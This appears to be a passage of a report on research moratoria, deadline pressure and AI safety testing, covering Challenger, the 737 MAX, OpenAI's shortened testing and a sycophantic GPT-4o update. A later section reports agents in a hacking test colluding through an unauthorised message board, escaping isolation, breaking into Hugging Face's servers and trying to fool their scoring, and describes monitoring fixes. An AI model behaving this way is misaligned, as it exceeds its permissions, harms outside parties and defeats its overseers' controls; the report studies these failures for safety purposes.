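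Some of the 38 had spent years working towards mirror bacteria. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research with that goal had stopped. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reported that several American funders had ruled out paying for such research and that a UNESCO committee had recommended a global moratorium, though no major scientific body had yet imposed one. In November 2026 mirror life was still perhaps 10 to 30 years away, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

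Scientists still disagree about where mirror-life research should stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, could help produce medicines but would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that continued progress could widen the range of people able to attempt one (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, described a possible way to detect mirror life, but it would work only after somebody had made it.

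### Why some held

| Case | Who had to stop | What they gave up | How others would notice a breach | What would end the halt | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Physicists in four countries | Prompt publication, perhaps funding | A paper in a journal | Certainty that printing was harmless | One team refused and the plan collapsed; a similar one worked in 1940 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three governments | New weapon designs | The explosion, unless it was underground | A test-ban treaty | The Soviet Union resumed after 34 months |
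| Biological weapons, from 1975 | All member states | A class of weapons | No inspections; defectors in practice | Nothing, as the ban was permanent | The Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Biologists worldwide | Two types of experiment for about seven months | Publication, or word from colleagues | Better evaluation or containment, with a meeting planned for early 1975 | No known breach |
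| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Laboratories seeking US government money | New funding for some virus research | Review of grants | A new government policy | Held, with exceptions, for over three years |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Anyone able to attempt it | Few foreseeable benefits | No reliable method yet | Convincing evidence of safety | No known attempt, and no formal moratorium |

Neither the number of parties nor the visibility of violations neatly explains which moratoria held. The nuclear test moratorium had only three parties, but it broke when the Soviet Union resumed testing in full view. The gene-splicing pause held in laboratories all over the world, and biologists apparently did not hide experiments even though they easily could have.

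The agreements that broke were those where cheating offered more to gain. Both restricted weapons that a government thought it might need against an enemy. The biologists who paused their research in 1974 gave up some months of work, which they could expect to publish later. Being able to detect cheating matters more as the gain grows, because someone with little reason to cheat hardly needs watching. A clear end condition also seems to have helped the biologists, who were waiting for a meeting, whereas the end of the nuclear test moratorium depended on a treaty that either side could block.

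Comparing the two fission plans is more informative than comparing moratoria in different fields, because the plans involved the same science and many of the same people. By 1940 there was less to gain from publishing and the danger was greater, and Breit could stop papers at the journals, which Szilard had been unable to do. But the war, the editors' cooperation and Breit's position all came within about a year, so even this comparison does not show which mattered most.

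Six cases cannot settle the question in general. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example here. These cases are also famous, and technologies that scientists quietly abandoned, or pauses that nobody joined, might show a different pattern. The cases are not independent either, since the biologists who discussed mirror life in 2025 deliberately met at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA.

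The outcomes are uncertain too. An observer in 1985 could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the defector had not yet come forward, and another halt on the list may have breaches that are still hidden. The nuclear test moratorium failed if the aim was a permanent stop, but it stopped American, British and Soviet tests for almost three years. Gene splicing proved far safer than people feared, and nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, so neither case shows how well scientists would resist a dangerous technology that worked and was profitable.

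### Is AI harder to halt, or easier?

Cheating on an AI pause could bring much larger gains than cheating in the biology cases, which makes a pause look much harder to keep. The gain-of-function pause affected 21 projects, whereas Alibaba alone has put tens of billions of dollars behind its plans for superintelligence. In 1974, no gene-splicing company had billions of dollars in revenue to protect, but AI companies already sell the products of the work they would have to halt. Berg's warning about economic self-interest therefore applies more strongly to AI than to the disputes he had in mind. Governments also see military value in AI, as they did in nuclear tests.

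Software is also easy to hide. Training an AI model causes no explosion for others to detect, and the finished model is a set of files that people can copy. The same computers can run permitted and forbidden work, so one can hide the other, much as Biopreparat's civilian status hid a weapons programme.

Training a frontier AI model is much harder to hide than the software it produces. It takes many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. These suppliers could have the kind of control that journal editors had in 1940 and a funding agency had in 2014. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, far fewer than the laboratories that had to cooperate in 1974.

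The Soviet case weakens this reply, because the biological programme's large sites did not expose it. Outsiders could see the buildings but needed an insider to explain what went on in them. It is likewise easier to find a data centre than to learn what it is computing, so verification needs more than satellite pictures. Controls on chips may also become less effective as algorithms improve, and they do little about models that companies have already trained.

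AI has one advantage over the Soviet programme. Its developers employ many people who change jobs, talk to colleagues at rival companies and, in some cases, have publicly asked for a slower pace. Scientists close to the work started the 1974 pause, and an insider exposed the Soviet violation. A state AI project run under military secrecy would lose much of this advantage.

The comparison also depends on what developers think they would gain by cheating. The two mirror-life scientists found it hard to imagine anyone wanting mirror bacteria as a weapon, because the harm would be indiscriminate. If AI developers thought the same about superintelligence, they would have little reason to build it in secret. But a government that expected to control the system would see it as closer to a nuclear weapon, and so would have more reason to cheat.

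Even developers who agreed about the danger would find it hard to stop, because the same research can be both useful and dangerous. Biologists have faced a milder form of this problem. Mirror proteins may make good medicines, and biologists disagree about how far to pursue research on mirror ribosomes, which is useful but leads towards something nobody wants. In AI, almost every step towards a dangerous system can also improve the product, and the product of the step that goes too far may sell best.

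## How a deadline leads a careful builder to a dangerous product

A team that means no harm and tests everything it builds may still release a dangerous AI system without knowing it, because a deadline left too little time to discover the danger. Competition makes such deadlines more likely, but a promise to customers or a shrinking budget can have the same effect. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this can happen even when there is only one developer.

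### From a late start to a missed fault

Suppose a company announces that it will release an AI model on 1 June and plans twelve weeks of testing before then. Building the model takes nine weeks longer than expected. Such delays are common. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which 60–80% of software projects ran late. Testing comes last, so if the release date stays fixed, only three weeks remain for it.

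An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, gives a sense of the cost. Assume that each week testers find about 22% of the faults that remain. The share still undiscovered after *t* weeks is then

*e*^(−*t*/4),

where the 4 is a time constant of four weeks. After twelve weeks of testing, 5% of the faults remain. After three weeks 47% remain, and after one week 78%. Cutting the testing time by three quarters therefore leaves more than nine times as many faults in the product. Real testers tend to find the easy faults first, so the last ones would probably take longer than the formula implies.

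The shorter schedule also makes it more likely that repairing a fault will delay the release. A fault that takes three weeks to repair causes no delay if testers find it at the start of a twelve-week schedule, but if they find it just before the release, the developer misses the date by three weeks, or longer if the repair needs testing too. Managers then have a reason to ask whether the fault is really serious, and often nobody can tell them, because there is no time to run the tests that would settle the question.

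An unresolved doubt about a model's safety delays its release if the company releases only what it has shown to be safe, but not if it releases any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous. A fixed date pushes a company towards the second rule, because the release will go ahead unless someone intervenes. If the release causes no harm, the next person who reports a similar fault will hear that it went well.

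### Deadlines that help and deadlines that harm

Research on ordinary software supports part of this account. Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers on time pressure. Among the studies that measured results, nine found lower quality under pressure, though some of the effects were statistically weak. Three found higher quality, but two of those results were not statistically significant and the third was a simple correlation.

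A study at one telecommunications company traced 40% of all defects to time pressure, including 17% of missing or wrong functions and 70% of faulty algorithms. Users soon notice a missing function, but a faulty algorithm may seem to work until it meets an unusual case. Haste may therefore produce more of the faults that are hardest to find. It also reduces the checking that could catch them. In a survey of 226 people, time pressure was the most common obstacle to reviewing code, and in a study of eight failed projects, six teams had skipped quality checks because of overambitious delivery dates.

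Moderate deadlines can also help. Nine of the studies in the review found that developers worked more efficiently under pressure, and only two found that they worked less efficiently. In two of the nine, the benefit reversed when the pressure became too great. In one experiment, hurried testers each found fewer defects but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers working separately would find 71% more defects than unhurried ones for the same total effort, so a developer short of time can make up for some of the loss by adding testers. In the calculation above, a team that found faults twice as fast would reach 5% in six weeks instead of twelve.

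Deadlines do not always stop people from raising concerns, either. Kuutila and colleagues describe one experiment in which people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news, and another in which they were less willing to continue a troubled project.

A developer's willingness to admit a problem may depend on how the admission would look beside a colleague's work. Robert Austin of Harvard Business School modelled this in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) gives one of Austin's examples, in which a team was late installing software in a new factory. The developers met the deadline by taking a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their part in it would be less obvious. A few months later the software failed and shut the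 factory down, which cost more than a late installation would have.

In the model, two developers each have a probability *p* of receiving a deadline that they cannot meet without a shortcut. Admitting a delay costs a developer *C* in reputation, but only if the other appears to be on time. A shortcut by one of them costs each of them *Q*, because bad software harms the whole company's image. If a developer with an impossible deadline expects the other to be honest, admitting the delay costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and a shortcut costs *Q*. Honesty is at least as good when

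*p* ≥ 1 − *Q*/*C*.

If *C* is 4 and *Q* is 2, the threshold is 50%. Below it, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and both take shortcuts. Above it, they are in a trust dilemma, and each can be honest without losing out if the other is honest too. Austin concluded that managers could eliminate shortcuts by setting impossible deadlines more often, because there is little shame in missing a date that everyone misses.

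Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, tested this prediction on students in Germany, using those values of *C* and *Q*. In the first experiment, 48 students chose between admitting a delay and taking shortcuts, with money at stake. Those who faced an impossible deadline admitted the delay 25% of the time when 40% of deadlines were impossible, and 79% of the time when 90% were. In the second experiment, 124 students did real web-programming tasks. The admission rate rose from 43% to 60%, but a comparison of pairs found no statistically significant trend.

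In Basten and colleagues' programming experiment, students in the 90% group took shortcuts on 36% of all tasks, compared with 26% in the 40% group. The 90% group was more honest about impossible deadlines but took more shortcuts overall because it faced such deadlines twice as often. These counts cast doubt on the researchers' conclusion that time pressure helps quality in the conditions they studied. In the model, developers who never face an impossible deadline take no shortcuts.

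INFORMS reports that Austin also recommended separating the targets that motivate developers from the estimates that managers use for planning. An AI company could do this by setting demanding internal targets while letting the release date move. That would be harder once it had promised investors a date, because they may not forgive a delay even though delays are common.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets and let hot gas escape. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes a conference call on the evening of 27 January in which engineers tried to stop the launch.

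The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. They advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any previous flight. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, argued that cold rubber would seal the joint too slowly, and pointed to the soot that had leaked past a seal on the coldest earlier flight. Others on the call asked him to quantify the danger, and he could not. A NASA official said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it.

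Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. One of them asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Earlier reviews had always required Thiokol to show that it was ready.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature rule after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because even if every flight had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance (0.96^24) of 24 successes in a row. And none of those flights had taken place in such cold.

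The Rogers Commission also investigated the launch schedule. NASA had struggled to fly nine missions in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986. Most of the problems that the commission traced to this pace, such as shorter crew training and a shortage of spare parts, did not cause the accident, but one concerned the O-rings. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, an inspection of that shuttle's boosters found eroded O-rings, too late for the formal review.

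Mulloy accepted that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. He said the remark was an objection to inventing a new rule on the eve of a flight. The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch.

The commission placed more of the blame on poor communication. After a seal failed in 1985, NASA put a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row. The senior officials who approved the Challenger launch did not know about the constraint, the waivers or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. An extra month would not have helped much if the warnings had still not reached them.

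### How a warning becomes normal

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the commission held that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first had a similar suspicion, that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. After years of work on NASA's records and interviews, she concluded that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). Mulloy, for example, was obeying NASA's rules when he issued his waivers, which were a documented procedure that followed an extra review.

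Vaughan's explanation is the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept departures from what they once considered safe. When a shuttle first returned with damaged O-rings, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger. They analysed it, judged that the seals had enough margin, and classified it as an acceptable risk. After the next flight succeeded, they treated that judgement as a precedent. Over several years they accepted more and more damage, and the engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had helped write the assessments that accepted it.

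The reviews that should have interrupted this process made it harder to see. At the lowest level, engineers argued for a whole day over thick packages of charts. The top-level review lasted ten minutes and covered two pages, which left out the contradictory data. One manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive rocket, while eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

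Schedule pressure is also part of Vaughan's explanation, but it acts more slowly there than in the story of a manager who gambles to meet a date. Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budget and judged the shuttle by its efficiency. Managers and engineers came to see compromises between cost, schedule and safety as normal. NASA was still willing to postpone individual flights. It had delayed Challenger three times and the flight before it seven times, and the engineers who opposed the launch had once obtained a two-month delay.

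Vaughan argues that the commission's own deadline distorted its findings. President Reagan gave it three months, so its members relied on summaries and keyword searches. They heard from the seven working engineers who had opposed the launch but from none who had favoured it. Most participants who read a draft of Vaughan's account accepted its interpretation, but Boisjoly complained that it made them "sound like puppets".

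Penalties may deter managers who knowingly gamble, but people who sincerely believe a risk is acceptable will not expect a penalty. They need to set a limit before the first warning and have someone outside the project who can hold them to it.

NASA repeated the problem even after learning about it from Challenger. In 2003, a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had come loose on earlier flights that landed safely. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* calls Vaughan's work prescient for this reason.

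### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in direct competition with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, a program that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air.

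Democratic staff of a committee of the US House of Representatives investigated for 18 months. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) rejects the idea of a single cause. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors:

- pressure on production;
- faulty assumptions about design and performance;
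- a culture of concealment;
- conflicts of interest among those who represented the regulator;
- Boeing's influence over its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Evidence of the time pressure on Boeing includes countdown clocks in its conference rooms. Representative Rick Larsen, quoted in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, said the clocks made it clear to employees that meeting the timetable mattered more than safety. JURIST notes that competition with Airbus also pushed Boeing to cut costs. A later launch date would have eased the time pressure without making the aircraft cheaper to develop.

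Extra weeks might not have exposed the other faults either. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly if MCAS misfired, and tests that used the same assumption could have gone on for months without showing it was wrong. Extra time would have helped if somebody had used it to test how ordinary pilots, who had not heard of MCAS, responded to a failed sensor. The committee did not work out how much of the disaster was due to the schedule, and there is no version of the programme without competition from Airbus to compare it with.

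A near miss the day before the first crash could have served as a warning. MCAS forced down the nose of the same aircraft on its way to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electrical power to the control that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warning messages in the maintenance log but left out the step that had saved the flight. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing's deadlines do not explain that omission, but as with the damaged O-rings, the people involved in the next flight learned little about the danger from the safe landing.

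Boeing and the FAA both suggested after the crashes that the certification had complied with the rules. The House Transportation Committee took this as proof that the rules were inadequate, since two planes of a model that met them had crashed. Like the tank detector, the model had a fault that its tests were not designed to find.

### Faults that more testing cannot find

The calculation at the start assumed that testers would eventually find every fault. Suppose instead that a model has 100 faults and the available tests can detect only 90.

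| Weeks of testing | Detectable faults left | Undetectable faults left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| 12 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 52 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A full year of testing leaves ten faults in place, and the testers would have no way of knowing this. By the end of week twelve, they would be finding about one new fault a week and could reasonably believe they had almost finished. Those tests could never reveal most of the remaining faults. More time would help find them only if someone used it to invent a different kind of test.

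AI developers have particular reasons to expect faults they cannot detect. Tests of a weaker model may not reveal what a stronger one will do. A model may also behave well in tests but badly among real users, and a sufficiently capable one may recognise that it is being tested. Boisjoly could point to a particular seal, the soot behind it, and a temperature below which to refuse a launch, whereas an engineer worried about an AI model may have only a few strange answers as evidence.

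AI can also shorten the time available for testing without anyone setting a deadline. Suppose AI assistance speeds up development so much that a company has three weeks to test each model instead of twelve, but makes its testers only twice as fast. The time constant falls from four weeks to two, and the share of detectable faults left after testing rises from 5% to *e*^(−3/2), or 22%. To keep it at 5%, the testers would have to become four times as fast.

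Safety work may well speed up less than development, because parts of it cannot be hurried. Some problems appear only after people have used a model for months, outside experts need time to examine it, and somebody has to decide whether an odd result matters. If development outpaces this work, a company may begin building its next model before it understands the last one. NASA similarly reviewed Challenger's readiness to launch before it had inspected the boosters from the previous shuttle flight. Automated testing could reverse this if it improved faster than development, but only for faults that the tests can detect.

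Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash, and Boeing redesigned MCAS. An AI company can likewise withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall copies it has published or someone has stolen. If a fault allowed a model to escape human control, the company might have no chance to correct it.

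## Testing time and unintended harm at AI companies

To show that hurry caused harm at an AI company, one would have to establish that a deadline or a rival led the company to take less care, and that the missing care would have prevented the harm. Most of the public evidence is about OpenAI, whose staff have talked to reporters and which has published accounts of two of its own failures.

### From months of testing to days

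In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new versions of its technology for dangers such as teaching users to build biological weapons. The next spring it was preparing to launch GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. Three people told the Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure meant to prevent catastrophic harm. The Post also reported that, before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party.

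The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week, and that a member of the team that assesses catastrophic risks described the timing as "squeezed". Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* quotes an OpenAI spokesman who acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said the company had not cut corners. Both accounts can be true, since a team can run every planned test in a week and still have no time to follow up an odd result. The launch is evidence that testing was rushed, but not that the rush caused harm. No catastrophe of the kind the tests were meant to detect is known to have followed, and the model may have been incapable of causing one.

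*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, due in April 2025. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the change to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of competitors, particularly companies such as China's DeepSeek that let anyone download their models. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

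The six-month and one-week testing periods are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had two more years of experience by 2025 and automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks. Also, not every tester lost time. METR, which tested o3 for OpenAI, had complained of a short testing period, and some readers took this to mean that the period had shrunk. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* clarifies that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time for o3 than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model.

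The most recent evidence on testing time is also anecdotal. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The 2025 complaint was of days instead of months, so the period that testers remember as normal may have shortened. But the two complaints probably came from different people, and neither report gives a measured average for any company.

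Outside testers may also get less than a week's work done in a week of access, because they often share one connection to a model and their use of it is capped. The tests have become more expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder test of hacking ability would require secret software flaws costing $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short testing periods on the testers' dependence on the companies. Companies choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. If Chan is right, testers might get little time even from a company with no close rival.

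### Releases every few weeks

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. The average gap was therefore just over two weeks. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. These figures do not establish a trend, because Google released separately named models while OpenAI revised a single model.

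A company can release models often and still test each one for a long time. For example, a company that releases a model every two weeks can spend twelve weeks testing each one if it tests six at a time. It would need about six times as many testers as it would to test one at a time, unless the models were similar enough for results from one to apply to the next. With the same number of testers, each model would get a sixth of their attention. Outsiders cannot tell which of these is happening at Google because staffing levels are mostly not public.

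### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

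Part of training a model is scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the kind that score well. The update added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. The company had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

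The good scores were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to judge such user trials, and it had trained the updated model on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval would naturally win it in the trial too. As in the tank story, the test had the same flaw as the training, so a longer trial of the same kind would not have helped. The expert testers were the only independent check, but like the engineers who argued against launching Challenger, they could not quantify their doubts.

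OpenAI mentions no deadline or competitor in its account. Two days of general use exposed the fault, so a more gradual release might have caught it while fewer people were affected. The company promised to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers for some updates, and to block a launch if testers had a bad impression of the model, even when the measurements looked good. The second promise would have stopped the April update if managers had kept it when a release date was close.

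### A hacking test that reached a real company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, runs models as agents, which take actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. Each agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI tried to isolate the agents from the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking to measure their full ability, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it disclosed the incident on 21 July.

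Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found an unauthorised way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service, and the 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks they discussed there. They then found a way onto the internet, and on 11 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

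Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some refused, but more than 90% of those already active on the board when the attack began soon joined.

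The attack did not raise the agents' scores. They had worked out the hidden data within hours of setting up the board, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. OpenAI first described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions, and in August still considered looking up answers online a primary reason for it. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

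The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other services. Between 13 and 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of research computers on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Booth judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and warned that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

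OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. One of the main model's training runs had reinforced increasingly complex cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on a task, even a hopeless one. They also adopted goals from one another. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another told it to go ahead.

OpenAI also found gaps in its supervision. It had programs that read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm, but did not run them on these tests. The version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Instead, OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

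There had been earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded and disabled the shared service. The security team repaired it, inadvertently erasing the message board, and the hacking tests resumed. The people who led that response did not know about the board or understand its importance, and by 8 July agents had built a new one. Similarly, NASA's senior officials approved Challenger's launch without knowing what the engineers knew.

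The damage happened during testing, so extra weeks of the same test, with the same weak isolation, would only have given the agents longer to break out. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued after the breach that a badly aligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests, so public release was no longer the important barrier. On that view, a company takes care mainly by isolating and monitoring its models from the start, and the number of weeks before release is a poor measure of how careful it is.

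### Did hurry contribute to the break-in?

Neither investigation traced the incident to time pressure. OpenAI did not list a deadline among the causes in its August account, and METR did not examine whether time pressure contributed. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI on seven agreed questions, mostly about how the agents had behaved and why. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

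The closest link between testing time and unintended harm comes from a press report. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times article of 29 September. According to the article, two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures in response. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, concluded that OpenAI had raced ahead despite the warning.

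If the report is accurate, executives put the release schedule ahead of a warning about monitoring, and OpenAI later found that monitoring would have raised the alarm in time. But the measures the employees wanted might not have caught these agents. The model that did most of the damage was also an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so OpenAI was not rushing to meet a launch date for it. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

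OpenAI switched off the filters that block hacking because it wanted to measure its models' full ability. That reason does not account for the lack of monitors, which could have watched the agents without interfering with the test. OpenAI might have left them out because it was in a hurry, or because it assumed the isolation would hold.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Competition may have weakened precautions at all three companies, but the similar failures could also have happened because the companies trained similar models in similar ways and none foresaw how well those models could hack.

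The companies slowed down afterwards despite competition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, for fear that hackers could use it, and that Anthropic stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, was still on hold in late August.

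OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite unresolved doubts about it.

Another change could help or hurt safety. OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biology and hacking into the teams that build the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that this puts the analysts beside the engineers, and that a separate team's warnings can be filed without being acted on. But analysts on the builders' teams may also have to work to the builders' deadlines.

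### How well each case supports the claim

The table ranks the four cases by how well they support the claim that competition shortened care.

| Rank | Case | Evidence of less care | Evidence that competition was the reason | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests of o3, 2025 | Eight staff and outside testers described much shorter periods | Press reports named rivals such as DeepSeek | None |
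| 2 | GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Three people described a rushed procedure, and OpenAI conceded that the launch was stressful | Leaders had set a launch date | None |
| 3 | Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | OpenAI did not monitor the tests | Executives reportedly cited a release schedule | Intrusion into a real company |
| 4 | GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts | None | Several days of flattery and bad advice |

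The first two are close. OpenAI's partial admission makes the 2024 account better supported, but a company can set a launch date for many reasons besides a rival. The table leaves out Google's run of releases because those releases don't show how carefully Google tested each model.

The two cases with the best evidence of rushing led to no known harm, and investigators did not attribute the two harmful cases to rushing. The record supports the claim that competition has shortened testing at OpenAI, but there is no confirmed case yet of shortened testing causing an accident. The record also covers too few companies to show how common either problem is.

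Outsiders see an unrepresentative sample of what happens inside these companies. Employees who think a week of testing is too short have more reason to call a reporter than colleagues who think it is enough. Accidents are also more likely to become public when they affect someone outside the company. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own models. A similar accident confined to a company's own network might stay secret.

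Even investigators invited by a company depend on it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR said the company removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the removals it disclosed. METR also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its wording. There were too many records for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them.

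Company staff know more but may have much to lose by talking. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that members of the group had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns. The researchers disputed this in a public letter.

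## What AI companies have written about when they would stop

Several AI companies have published conditions under which they would hold back a model or stop building more capable ones, though outsiders rarely see how carefully a company works. The companies have rewritten many of these promises since 2018, and several now depend on what rivals do.

### A promise to step aside

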